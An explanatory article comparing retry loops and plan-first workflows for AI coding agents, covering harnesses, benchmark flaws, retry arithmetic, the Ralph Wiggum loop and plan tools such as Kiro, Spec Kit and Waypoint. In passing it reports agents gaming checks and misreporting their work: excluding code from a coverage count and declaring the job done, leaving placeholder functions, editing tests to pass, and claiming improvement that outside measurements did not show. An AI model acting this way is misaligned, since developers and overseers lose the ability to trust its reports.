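# Iterating or planning first with AI coding agents, and the limits that stop runaway attempts

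## What is the choice between iterating and planning first?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, where it reads and edits files, runs commands and gets the results back. A person describes a bug to fix or a feature to add, and the agent works on the code until something stops it. There are two broad ways to organise this work. The agent can iterate, which means it makes a change, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. Or it can follow a plan-first workflow, in which the agent or a person researches the task and writes a plan before anyone edits any code.

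An agent that iterates can use up its budget on retries without getting any closer to a correct result, which is the main reason developers cap turns, retries and spending. Planning first takes time on every task, including tasks that don't need a plan, and a wrong plan can misdirect the whole job.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The program around it, called the harness, adds these abilities. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the harness as the layer that gives a stateless model tools, memory, permission limits, feedback and a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment where code can run safely. Many researchers call the harness a "scaffold".

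A coding agent works in turns. At the start of each turn, the harness sends the model the task, a list of the tools it may use and the record of everything so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a request, such as to search the code for a word or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the record and calls the model again to start the next turn. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that seven of them use this plain cycle as their main control structure.

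The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the record each time, and the record grows. It has to fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at one call, counted in word fragments called tokens. When the record nears that limit, the harness has to shorten it. The harness may cut the oldest turns, drop bulky tool output or have a model write a summary. Rombaut counted seven such strategies across the 13 agents. Any of them can lose something useful, such as why the agent gave up on an approach thirty turns earlier.

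An attempt is one run of the agent at a task, from start to submission or cut-off, and the full record of its turns is its trajectory. A trajectory can end in three ways:

- The model signals that it has finished, for example by calling a "submit" command.
- A verifier passes the work. A verifier is whatever decides that work is done: a test suite, a compiler, a second model or a person.
- The run hits a limit on turns, tokens, time or money.

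A completion signal is only the model's own judgment of its work. A passing test is evidence from outside the model, though only about the behaviour the test covers. A run that hits its limit may have been one turn from success or far from it.

An agent may run inside a retry loop, a program that starts the agent again until a check passes or the loop reaches a cap. Each pass of the loop is an iteration, and one iteration usually contains many turns. People also say, more loosely, that an agent "iterates" when it repairs its own failing code within a single attempt.

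### One feature, built both ways

Suppose a small firm has a web application where employees record their expenses. Its developer wants to add a button that downloads the records as a CSV file, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open.

To build the export by iterating, the developer first writes three tests, which check that the export address returns a file, that the first line holds the column names, and that the number of rows matches the number of records. The agent spends a few turns finding the page that lists expenses and reading the code behind it. It then writes an export function and runs the tests, but gets an error because it has the name of a database column wrong. After it corrects the name, two tests pass and the third fails because of a stray blank row. It makes one more edit, and all three pass. If the agent had got stuck, a retry loop could have discarded the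 work and started again, or had a new attempt continue from the half-finished code.

In the plan-first version, the agent may at first read the code but not edit it. It finds that the expenses page already has a function for applying the user's filters, that a separate check stops employees from seeing each other's records, and that the application has a queue for slow jobs. It then writes a one-page plan listing the files it will change, the functions it will reuse and the tests it will add. In the plan, it also asks whether the export should include every record or only those that match the user's filters. The developer answers the question, removes a settings page that nobody asked for and approves the rest. The agent edits the code only after this approval, and it still runs tests and fixes errors as it goes.

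Iterating mostly takes computation, plus whatever time the developer spends on the tests. Planning takes more of the developer's attention, and the agent uses tokens on reading and drafting before it writes any code for the feature. For a job this small, writing and reviewing the plan could easily take longer than writing the code.

The iterated export can pass all three tests and still be wrong. No test checks the user's permissions, so a version that lets any employee export everyone's expenses would pass if the test data belongs to a single user. The tests would also miss a second copy of the filtering code, which somebody will later update in one place and forget in the other. An agent can even make the tests pass by editing them. Planning has a fair chance of avoiding the first two faults because the research step found the permission check and the existing filter. But a plan can't be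 run to expose its mistakes. If the agent misread the filter function and the developer approved the plan without opening the file, the mistake goes into everything built afterwards, quite possibly including the new tests.

### Between the two ends

Most real agents fall between these two versions. Rombaut identified five building blocks in the 13 agents: the plain loop, a cycle of generating code and using tests to repair it, planning followed by execution, multiple attempts, and tree search, which means exploring several possible next steps and following the promising ones. Eleven of the 13 agents combine more than one of these.

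Three agents mix the two approaches in different ways. AutoCodeRover searches the code in one stage and writes the fix in a later one, but each stage runs a loop of many turns. Aider lets the user choose the files. After the model produces an edit, Aider runs the tests and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) and returns any errors to the model, up to a set number of times. Agentless follows a fixed sequence with no feedback between stages, but it still makes many attempts. It locates the relevant code, generates 20 candidate fixes independently by default, and chooses among them by majority vote. Rombaut's study left out closed products such as Cursor and did not measure which designs work better.

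Planning also comes in degrees. A one-line instruction to "plan first" takes almost no effort, but it adds no information about the code and no second reviewer. The plan for the export button used both. Findings about the first kind of planning are weak evidence about the second, although people often cite the two interchangeably.

### How researchers test coding agents

To find out which way of working succeeds more often, researchers need many tasks with a known right answer. The standard source has been SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a resolved report or request with the code change that resolved it. The agent gets the text of the report or request and the code from before the change, but not the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem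 is fixed, while the rest already pass and check that the fix broke nothing else. The agent's solve rate is the share of tasks on which it passes every test.

Some of the original tasks were unfair because their reports were vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a more reliable subset, and for about a year and a half AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models.

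In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. One task requires a tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a sound solution that uses any other name fails. OpenAI chose the audited tasks for their difficulty, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks, about 82 of them, make up at least 16% of its 500 tasks.

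The other reason is that the projects and their fixes are public, and some were in the models' training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task text, for certain tasks. This exposure can also help a model pass tests that require details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used remembered release notes from the project to supply a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not request.

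OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. The best models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the tasks had tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass.

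A score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor guide to which current model is best, but it remains useful for comparing methods. If researchers give the same model the same tasks with and without a planning step, the bad tests and memorized fixes are present in both runs, so a difference in solve rate is still meaningful. The benchmark may understate the benefit of planning, however, because tasks that are almost impossible to pass legitimately shrink any gap between methods, and a model that has partly memorized the fix gains less from researching the code. Comparisons that change both the model and the method are much weaker. Rombaut declined to rank the 13 agents by their scores because each score mixes the effect of the harness with those of the model, the prompts and incidental settings such as cost caps.

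### How much an agent can do unaided

The choice matters more as people hand over larger jobs. The most cited measure of job size is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) proposed the measure and put it at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

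Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent runs alone for 27 hours.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the completion times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

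The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They are self-contained, they state clearly what counts as success, and a program can grade them, which is close to ideal for an agent that iterates against a verifier. An employee's task usually depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the code, which the research step of a plan tries to gather. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. His comparison uses an 80% success rate and estimates derived from a separate capability index, so it does not overturn the 27-hour measurement,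 but it is a reason not to treat 27 hours as the size of job one can safely hand over in an ordinary codebase.

A 50% success rate can include tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same agent again could have helped only on the tasks with mixed results. The tasks it always failed needed a stronger model, better information about the task, or another approach.

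## How does a retry loop work, and when does trying again help?

An agent that has failed a task can try again in three ways, which differ in how much of the failed work it keeps. It can repair its code in the same session, with the record of everything it tried still in its context. It can restart in a new session, which begins with an empty context but keeps the files as the last session left them. Or it can make independent attempts, each from the original code and without knowledge of the others, after which a verifier picks one. The 20 candidate fixes that Agentless generates are independent attempts.

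During repair, the agent can see the error message and what it has already ruled out. Its context also contains every wrong idea it has had so far, and each turn gets more expensive as the context grows. A restart removes the wrong ideas from the context but leaves the code changes based on them. Independent attempts each start with a fresh context and the original code, but each one has to find the relevant files and build the fix from scratch.

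### The Ralph Wiggum loop

The best-known retry loop restarts a coding agent with the same prompt every time the agent exits. The developer Geoffrey Huntley described it in July 2025 in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* and named it after the boy in *The Simpsons*. Its simplest form is one line of Bash, the command language of Unix systems: `while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`. Here the prompt is stored in `PROMPT.md`, and the agent is Anthropic's Claude Code.

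Before the loop starts, the developer discusses the requirements with the agent at length and has it write them up as specifications, one per file. A separate planning prompt then has the agent compare the specifications with the existing code and list what is missing, in order of priority, in a file called `fix_plan.md`. Each pass of the loop then goes like this:

1. The script starts a new session with an empty context and the usual prompt.
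2. The agent reads the specifications and `fix_plan.md`, and picks the item it considers most important.
3. It searches the code for that item before writing anything, because a careless search can lead it to build the same feature twice.
4. It writes the code and runs the tests for that part of the program.
5. Once the tests pass, it updates `fix_plan.md` and commits the change, which saves a snapshot that a person can later restore. It adds anything it has learned about building the program to a notes file, `AGENT.md`.
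6. The session ends, and the script starts the next one.

Huntley chose this design mainly because of the context window. He estimates that about 170,000 tokens are usable and finds that results get worse as the window fills, so he wants each session to do one small thing and end. He accepts that rereading the specifications on every pass wastes tokens. He also expects some passes to go wrong and relies on later ones to fix them, which he calls "eventual consistency". He relaxes the rule of one item per pass when a project is going well, and his later prompt asked for ten.

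Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language called CURSED, and he supervised the work more than you might expect from a one-line script. He watched the output for bad habits and changed the prompt when he saw one. He threw away the to-do list many times and had the agent write a new one. Some mornings the code did not compile, and he had to choose between resetting it to an earlier commit and writing new prompts to fix it.

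The one-line version also never stops by itself, but later versions add a stopping condition. The script in the *Ralph Cursor Guide*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, replaces an outdated pattern throughout a codebase. It exits when a text search finds no remaining uses of the pattern and the compiler reports no errors, or when it reaches its iteration cap, regardless of whether the agent says it has finished.

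Anthropic had released an official Ralph plugin for Claude Code by late 2025, according to Hernandez's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*. Unlike Huntley's script, the plugin keeps the agent in the same session. *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026) reproduces the code, which blocks the agent from exiting and inserts the prompt again. The context therefore keeps filling up, and on the seventh pass it still contains the agent's bad decisions from the third. This makes the plugin a form of repair, and it is why Pocock recommends the script in *Why the Anthropic Ralph plugin sucks (use a bash loop instead)*. Praise or criticism of "Ralph" can refer to either one. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends continuing in one session if the work fits in a single context window and using fresh sessions if it doesn't.

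Critics reply that small misreadings accumulate. *Ralph Wiggum Loop Honest Reviews* (2026) summarises a Reddit thread whose author asked how an agent can build on its own work over many sessions without user feedback. Starting each session with a fresh context doesn't remove this problem, because the agent still builds on any misunderstanding left in the code or tests as if it were correct. Armin Ronacher, an experienced open-source developer, describes a related problem in *The Coming Loop* (2026), which is that models tend to handle a failure where it occurs, for example by adding a fallback for malformed data, when it would be better to make malformed data impossible. Each pass of a loop can add another such defence, so the program looks sturdier while people understand it less.

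Huntley answers that more passes with different prompts can fix anything a loop gets wrong, but his own account gives the critics some support. One of the CURSED specifications defined the same keyword twice, for two opposing purposes, and the loop worked from it for a month before Huntley noticed. He also says he would never use the technique on an existing codebase, and that on a new one he expects it to get about 90% of the way. Neither he nor Ronacher measured anything, so their disagreement rests on experience with different kinds of code. Ronacher does report good results from loops that port a program to another language or search for speed improvements, where the old program or a benchmark shows whether a change worked.

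### How much another try adds

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3 and five tries, that is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

The formula applies to a single task, so it misleads when people put an average solve rate into it. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task in one half of a set and no chance on the other half, its average is 30%. With five tries per task, the agent solves almost all of the first half and none of the second, or about 49% of the set.

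| Tries | Share solved if every task has *p* = 0.3 | Share solved if half have *p* = 0.6 and half have *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Retrying stops helping much because the early tries solve most of the tasks that can be solved by trying again, leaving those that can't. Each failure therefore makes it more likely that the agent's task is hopeless. In the mixed example, that chance starts at 50%, rises to 71% after one failure and reaches 94% after three, at which point a fourth try has less than a 4% chance of success.

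Real tasks are more divided than this. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs by three open-weight models on real repository issues, using two harnesses. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 if two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 in the four combinations of model and harness, whereas in the mixed example above it would be 0.43. On these issues, an agent that had failed once usually failed again.

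The formula does not apply to repair or restarts, because each try then depends on the one before. An informative error message can raise *p* for the next try, and a wrong assumption left in the code can lower it.

### Why the result depends on the verifier

A correct attempt is only useful if something recognises it as correct. In *SWE-World* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt each. When the model made eight independent attempts at each task and a verifier model chose among them, the solve rate rose to 68.2% with a verifier that first predicted a detailed test report, but only to 59.4% and 59.6% with two older verifiers.

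A retry loop also stops at the first attempt the verifier accepts, so more retries make a weak verifier less trustworthy by giving bad code more chances to pass. If the tests in the mixed example pass one wrong attempt in ten, then with a single try per task they accept 37% of the attempts, and about 19% of those are wrong. With up to five tries, they accept a result on 70% of the tasks, but about a third of the accepted results are wrong. On the hopeless tasks, every accepted result is wrong, and a loop with up to twenty tries would accept one 88% of the time.

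This arithmetic covers only accidental false passes, but an agent that can see or edit the checks may also satisfy them without doing the task. In *11 Tips For AI Coding With Ralph Wiggum*, Pocock describes a loop meant to extend a project's test coverage, the share of the code that its tests run. The agent skipped the internal commands, excluded them from the coverage calculation and reported that it was done. Huntley had trouble with placeholder functions, which let a program compile without the features they stand in for. He warned against them in capital letters in his prompt, but told readers to expect the agent to ignore the warning at first. He also ran extra passes to find placeholders and add them to the to-do list.

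Some harnesses use a second model as the judge. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a feature of OpenHands in which a language model reviews each finished run and either sends the agent back to work or stops. A model judge is useful where no test exists, but if it reads only the agent's account of its work, it can accept the agent's mistakes. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) cites research by Park and Choi in which an agent reported improvement while outside measurements showed none.

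A developer whom Tessl quotes doubts that Ralph works at all unless the agent can validate the whole feature by itself. Factor (2026), in *The Ralph Wiggum Loop Isn’t a Strategy*, argues that the loop is the easy part, and that it only wastes time and money without a way to tell whether a result is better. Ronacher thinks a rough signal can be enough to drive another useful pass when people will treat the output as an experiment. For code that will go into service without anyone reading it, the arithmetic supports the sceptics' stricter requirement.

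### Repair against fresh attempts at equal cost

Five tries usually beat one, so useful comparisons give each approach the same budget. Their results vary, depending largely on how much useful work a fresh attempt discards and how much an early wrong choice hinders the agent.

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues concluded that repair was "not a silver bullet". GPT-4 benefited, but weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve and sometimes did worse. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested repair on seven newer models using HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each model got up to four rounds of repair, and all seven improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. Models fixed about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of those in which the code ran and gave the wrong answer, where the message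 shows that something is wrong but not why.

For four of the models, Arimbur also compared repair with five independent samples. Llama 3.3 70B reached 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with samples, Llama 4 Scout reached 89.6% and 86.0%, and Qwen3 32B tied at 92.7%. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with independent samples, at 79.9% against 76.8%. Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens, but the comparison favours repair because it stopped as soon as the code passed, while the sampling runs produced five solutions even for problems that the first one solved. The two methods also used different randomness settings. The experiment does support the claim that most of these models could make use of an error message, on problems that are easy by current standards.

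Two other studies qualify the case for repair. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that repair becomes less effective with each round, and that a fresh start at a well-chosen moment improved all six models tested, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 72.6% to 82.8%. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested agents that act by writing short programs, on 252 tasks that they had failed at first. With a limit of 2,000 or 5,000 tokens, retries with guidance recovered about 15 percentage points more of the failures than fresh samples did. But guidance written for a different type of failure worked as well as matching guidance. Within five retries, agents recovered 86.1% of failures with the mismatched guidance and 85.3% with the matching guidance. They seem to have needed a general reminder more than a diagnosis of the failure.

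Independent attempts have their clearest advantage in competitive programming. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared repeated single calls to a model, one long agent run that could execute and debug code, and three agent runs with a third of the money each. It used 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces and allowed up to $2 per problem. The single calls solved the most problems at every budget, for every model tested and at every level of difficulty. In the paper's scaling test, the cost of an agent run grew almost with the square of the number of calls, because each call includes the record of the earlier ones.

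Dong and Shigida give a rule for choosing between methods. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget *C* pays for *C*/*c* attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*). The best method is therefore the one with the highest value of −ln(1 − *p*)/*c*. If a long attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, while a short one costs 25 cents and succeeds 20% of the time, the long attempt scores 0.69 and the short one 0.89. For $1, four short attempts have a 59% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for one long attempt. The value of *p* must be specific to the task, because an average over mixed tasks reintroduces the error described above. Contest problems are stated in full on one page, so a new attempt has nothing to rediscover. Dong and Shigida do not extend their conclusion to software engineering, where an agent must first explore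 the code.

On very long jobs, the best approach can lie between one session and many. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex, Kimi Code and Gemini CLI up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. The agents used models from earlier in 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken. Every submission got a numerical score, so the researchers could track progress within a session. They expressed that progress as an Elo rating, the scale used in chess. Independent sampling provides a fixed standard on this scale. If one side has ten times as many samples as the other, the odds are ten to one that it has the best one, which corresponds to 400 Elo points. Sampling therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task.

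Several agents at first improved faster than that within a single session, so their accumulated work was helping them, but all four later fell below the standard. On a puzzle about packing shapes, Kimi Code's crossover came at 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing a budget of 100 million among three sessions. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, so they would produce the better solution about 82% and 89% of the time, respectively. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that an agent commits early to an approach and finds it increasingly hard to leave, so extra tokens only refine what it has. The crossover varied between tasks, and nobody has yet shown how to predict it without running the long sessions first.

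In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar middle ground with agents that work together. They used 100 agents on each of 12 long tasks, with a verifier that scored every attempt. Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 independent agents on 10 of the tasks, and better than a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tested that setup.

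In ordinary repositories, a fresh attempt repeats a lot of work because the agent spends much of its effort reading code. *SWE-Lego* (2026) compared longer attempts with more attempts on SWE-bench Verified, measuring both by waiting time. Up to a point, extra time helped most when it allowed more turns in each attempt. After that, the gains came mainly from running more attempts in parallel. Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to test whether an agent does better by abandoning a run at 20,000 tokens and restarting from the original code, under the same cap on total tokens. With caps of 75,000 and 100,000 tokens, letting the first run continue solved more tasks at lower cost in 111 of 112 settings. In one of those settings, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks and restarting solved 20.7%. The new attempt had to repeat the exploration with less budget, and nothing in the first 20,000 tokens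 reliably showed which attempts at a task would fail. The experiment covers only runs cut off partway, so it doesn't show that a second attempt is a mistake after the first has finished and failed.

Saving part of the earlier work doesn't always help either. *Returning to Development States* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, a million tokens for each try at five command-line tasks. The tokens were used either for three fresh attempts or for one attempt and up to two branches that resumed from a saved state of it. Fresh attempts solved more overall, 17 of 25, although branching rescued 67% of failed first attempts on one task. The tasks were deliberately of medium difficulty, where fresh attempts help most.

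*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) tries to keep the earlier edits without letting them mislead the agent in the new session. When a small monitoring model predicts that a run will fail, the harness starts a fresh one and offers the old edits as an overlay, which the agent can inspect, apply and remove with a command. The prompt warns that the edits may be wrong and tells the agent to reproduce the bug before applying them. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the solve rate from 66.6% without restarts to 71.8%. Restarting without the old edits raised it only to 66.8%.

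## How does a plan-first workflow work?

An agent that starts over from the original code has to explore it again, and one that keeps the earlier edits may keep their mistakes too. A plan-first workflow is meant to avoid both problems by having the agent record what it learns in a plan, which a person can correct and the agent can read in a later session.

### From research to finished code

The agent starts with research, and at this stage it may read the code but not change it. This should stop it from committing to an approach before it has found the functions it ought to reuse. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, while the harness blocks edits to the source code until the developer approves. The block does not apply in terminal sessions where the developer has made it possible to bypass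 permission checks. Kiro's *Plan mode* describes a stricter version in Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, where the agent can read and search but cannot run commands. A Claude Code agent can therefore reproduce a bug while it plans, but a Kiro agent has to work out the cause by reading.

Reading the code won't settle what the user wants, so the agent may also ask questions. Sharma's post from Kiro's product team, *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, gives the example of a requirement to "remove the record". One developer would delete the record permanently, while another would hide it so that someone could restore it. Kiro has an optional check that generates several readings of each requirement and asks the developer to choose if the readings differ. It also uses formal logic to look for requirements that no program could satisfy together.

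The agent then writes the plan. For the CSV export described earlier, a short plan file might look like this:

```
# Plan: download expenses as a CSV file

Goal: a button on the expenses page that downloads expense records.
Out of scope: other file formats, a settings page.

The apply_filters() function in expenses/list.py already applies the user's filters, and visible_to() in expenses/access.py hides other employees' records. The number of records in the largest account has not been checked.

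Assumption
- Exports are small enough to build while the user waits.
  If this is wrong, use the existing queue for slow jobs.

Question for the developer
- Every record, or only those that match the current filters?

Tasks
1. Write the export function, using apply_filters() and visible_to().
   Done when: all tests pass, including one with two employees.
2. Add the button.
   Done when: a person has opened the file in a spreadsheet program.
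```

The out-of-scope line should keep the agent from adding unrequested features. The file and function names let the developer check findings in the code, and the unchecked and assumed items show where the plan is most likely to fail. Each task ends with a testable condition, so judging whether it is done doesn't depend on the agent's opinion.

A person reviews the plan next, because correcting a sentence takes less work than correcting the code built on it. In Claude Code, the developer can edit the plan in a text editor, ask the agent to keep planning, or approve the plan. When approving it, the developer chooses whether to let the agent work with few interruptions or to confirm each edit.

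The agent then carries out the plan in small pieces. A person can read a small change in one sitting, and if a check fails, there are few places to look for the fault. Small pieces can also save time. Kiro works out which tasks depend on each other and runs the others at the same time, unless they touch the same files. Sharma reports that some large jobs fell from over an hour to about a quarter of that, but calls the evidence anecdotal.

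Passing tests don't prove that the agent did everything in the plan, so some workflows also compare the code with the plan. Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub that works with many coding agents, does this with a command called `converge`. According to GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, the agent compares the code with the planning documents and adds a task for every gap it finds. The developer has the agent carry out those tasks and runs `converge` again, repeating both steps until the agent finds no more gaps. This is a retry loop inside a plan-first workflow, and its verifier is a language model, so it can accept bad work as any other model judge can.

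If the agent discovers during the work that the plan is wrong, somebody has to revise the plan as well as the code, or the remaining tasks will follow the old plan.

### How binding the plan is

In a plan mode, the only rule the harness enforces is that the agent may not edit before the plan is approved. After that, the plan is just part of the text the model reads, and the model can depart from it. Claude Code's permission settings still control which kinds of action the agent may take, but they don't stop it from skipping a step in the plan. Kiro passes the approved plan to the agent that will write the code, and otherwise keeps it only in the conversation. Kiro recommends its plan mode for tasks that take 15 to 60 minutes to implement.

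Kiro offers specs for larger jobs. Its documentation describes three files, which the agent writes in order: the requirements, a technical design and a list of tasks. In the standard workflow, the developer approves each file before the agent writes the next. Kiro's *Feature Specs* gives a fixed sentence pattern for requirements, which makes them easier to turn into tests. For example, a requirement for the export would read "WHEN an employee downloads expenses THE SYSTEM SHALL include only records that the employee may see". A developer who already has an architecture in mind can start with the design and have the agent derive the requirements from it.

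Spec Kit follows a similar order with more checks. The developer first sets general principles for the project, which Spec Kit calls a constitution, and then describes what to build and why, leaving the choice of technology for later. The agent asks about anything unclear, writes a technical plan and breaks it into tasks. Before coding, it checks the documents for contradictions and, if the developer has left items on a quality checklist unticked, asks whether to go ahead. A shorter path for small features skips the constitution and most of these checks.

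All these documents still rely on the model to follow instructions. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* explains that the commands are shortcuts to complex prompts, and an agent can disregard a prompt. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that this happened often when she tried Kiro, Spec Kit and a third tool, Tessl, in September 2025. In one of her tests, Spec Kit's research step correctly described classes that already existed in the code, but the agent later took those descriptions for a new specification and created duplicates. She also saw the agent apply an article of the constitution too strictly and do far more than the task needed. All three tools and the models have changed since then, but research should prevent faults like the duplicated classes.

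The tools' makers mostly respond by adding checks, such as `converge`. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* (Zhang and Xia, 2026) describes another, a command that reports where the code changes differ from the specification. If the agent breaks an explicit rule, Zhang and Xia rewrite the rule to be clearer or more prominent. They also point out that a model can compare the code with the specification, but only a person can tell whether the specification still matches what the business wants.

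A fixed pipeline is the most binding form of plan-first workflow, because ordinary program code sets the order of the steps. Agentless, for example, runs a search, then generates candidate fixes, then takes a majority vote. The model can't skip the search or start editing during it. It also can't return to the search later, so if it locates the wrong file, the fixes based on that file will be wrong too.

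Agentless also has no plan for a person to review. Its designers chose the steps in advance, and every task must follow the same ones, whatever the bug. This works well for repairs, which nearly always consist of finding a fault and changing a few lines. It would work less well for the expense export, where the main uncertainty was what the user wanted.

### The burden of review

A plan that constrains an agent more tightly usually gives the developer more to read. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with a total of 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced a large set of repetitive files for a medium-sized feature. She never finished the feature, and thought she could have built it with an ordinary coding agent in the time she spent running Spec Kit and reviewing its output. "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files", she wrote. She still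 often writes some form of specification before using an agent, so her objection is to the volume of text and to using one elaborate process for problems of every size.

Sharma concedes that approving each step can be more process than a problem needs. Kiro addresses this with a mode that asks its questions at the start and then writes all three files without stopping for approval. This saves time by removing most of the review, and Kiro's *Quick Spec* advises developers to keep the approval steps for unfamiliar or high-stakes work. For a simple error, Kiro's *Best practices* recommends a quick fix in chat without a specification.

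Zhang and Xia take the opposite approach and use six steps, most of which include a review. They argue that people will skim one long plan and approve it by default, but can engage with a smaller decision at each step. Neither they nor Kiro provide data on how carefully people review in these workflows.

For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about how they review plans. Several skimmed plans or accepted ones they didn't fully understand, and the researchers designed a review tool for readers like these. A Waypoint plan is a file in the project that starts by listing what the agent inspected and what it could not reach. It labels each important assumption by its support: evidence from the code, a named outside source, a test planned for later, or nothing. It shows unusual design choices with the alternatives the agent rejected, and folds away details that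 only the agent needs.

The developer can comment on any passage, edit it, reject an assumption or add a condition that the finished work must meet. The agent then writes a new version, and Waypoint keeps the old one with its comments. The agent may start coding only when the developer clicks "Accept plan". It must attach evidence, such as test output, to each condition it marks as met, and it can't mark conditions reserved for human judgment.

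Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Each of 16 developers planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager, using Waypoint for one and a plan mode for the other. One feature was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users pin and reorder items within a list. Half the developers used Claude Sonnet 5 and half used GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help.

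| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Review comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| – about tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| – about what the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| – about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average number of test cases added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
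| Average implementation time | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average implementation cost | $3.29 | $4.15 |

With Waypoint, the developers spent more of their effort on the software and less on making the plan readable. Review still took more than twice as long, and the developer made no comments in seven of the 32 sessions.

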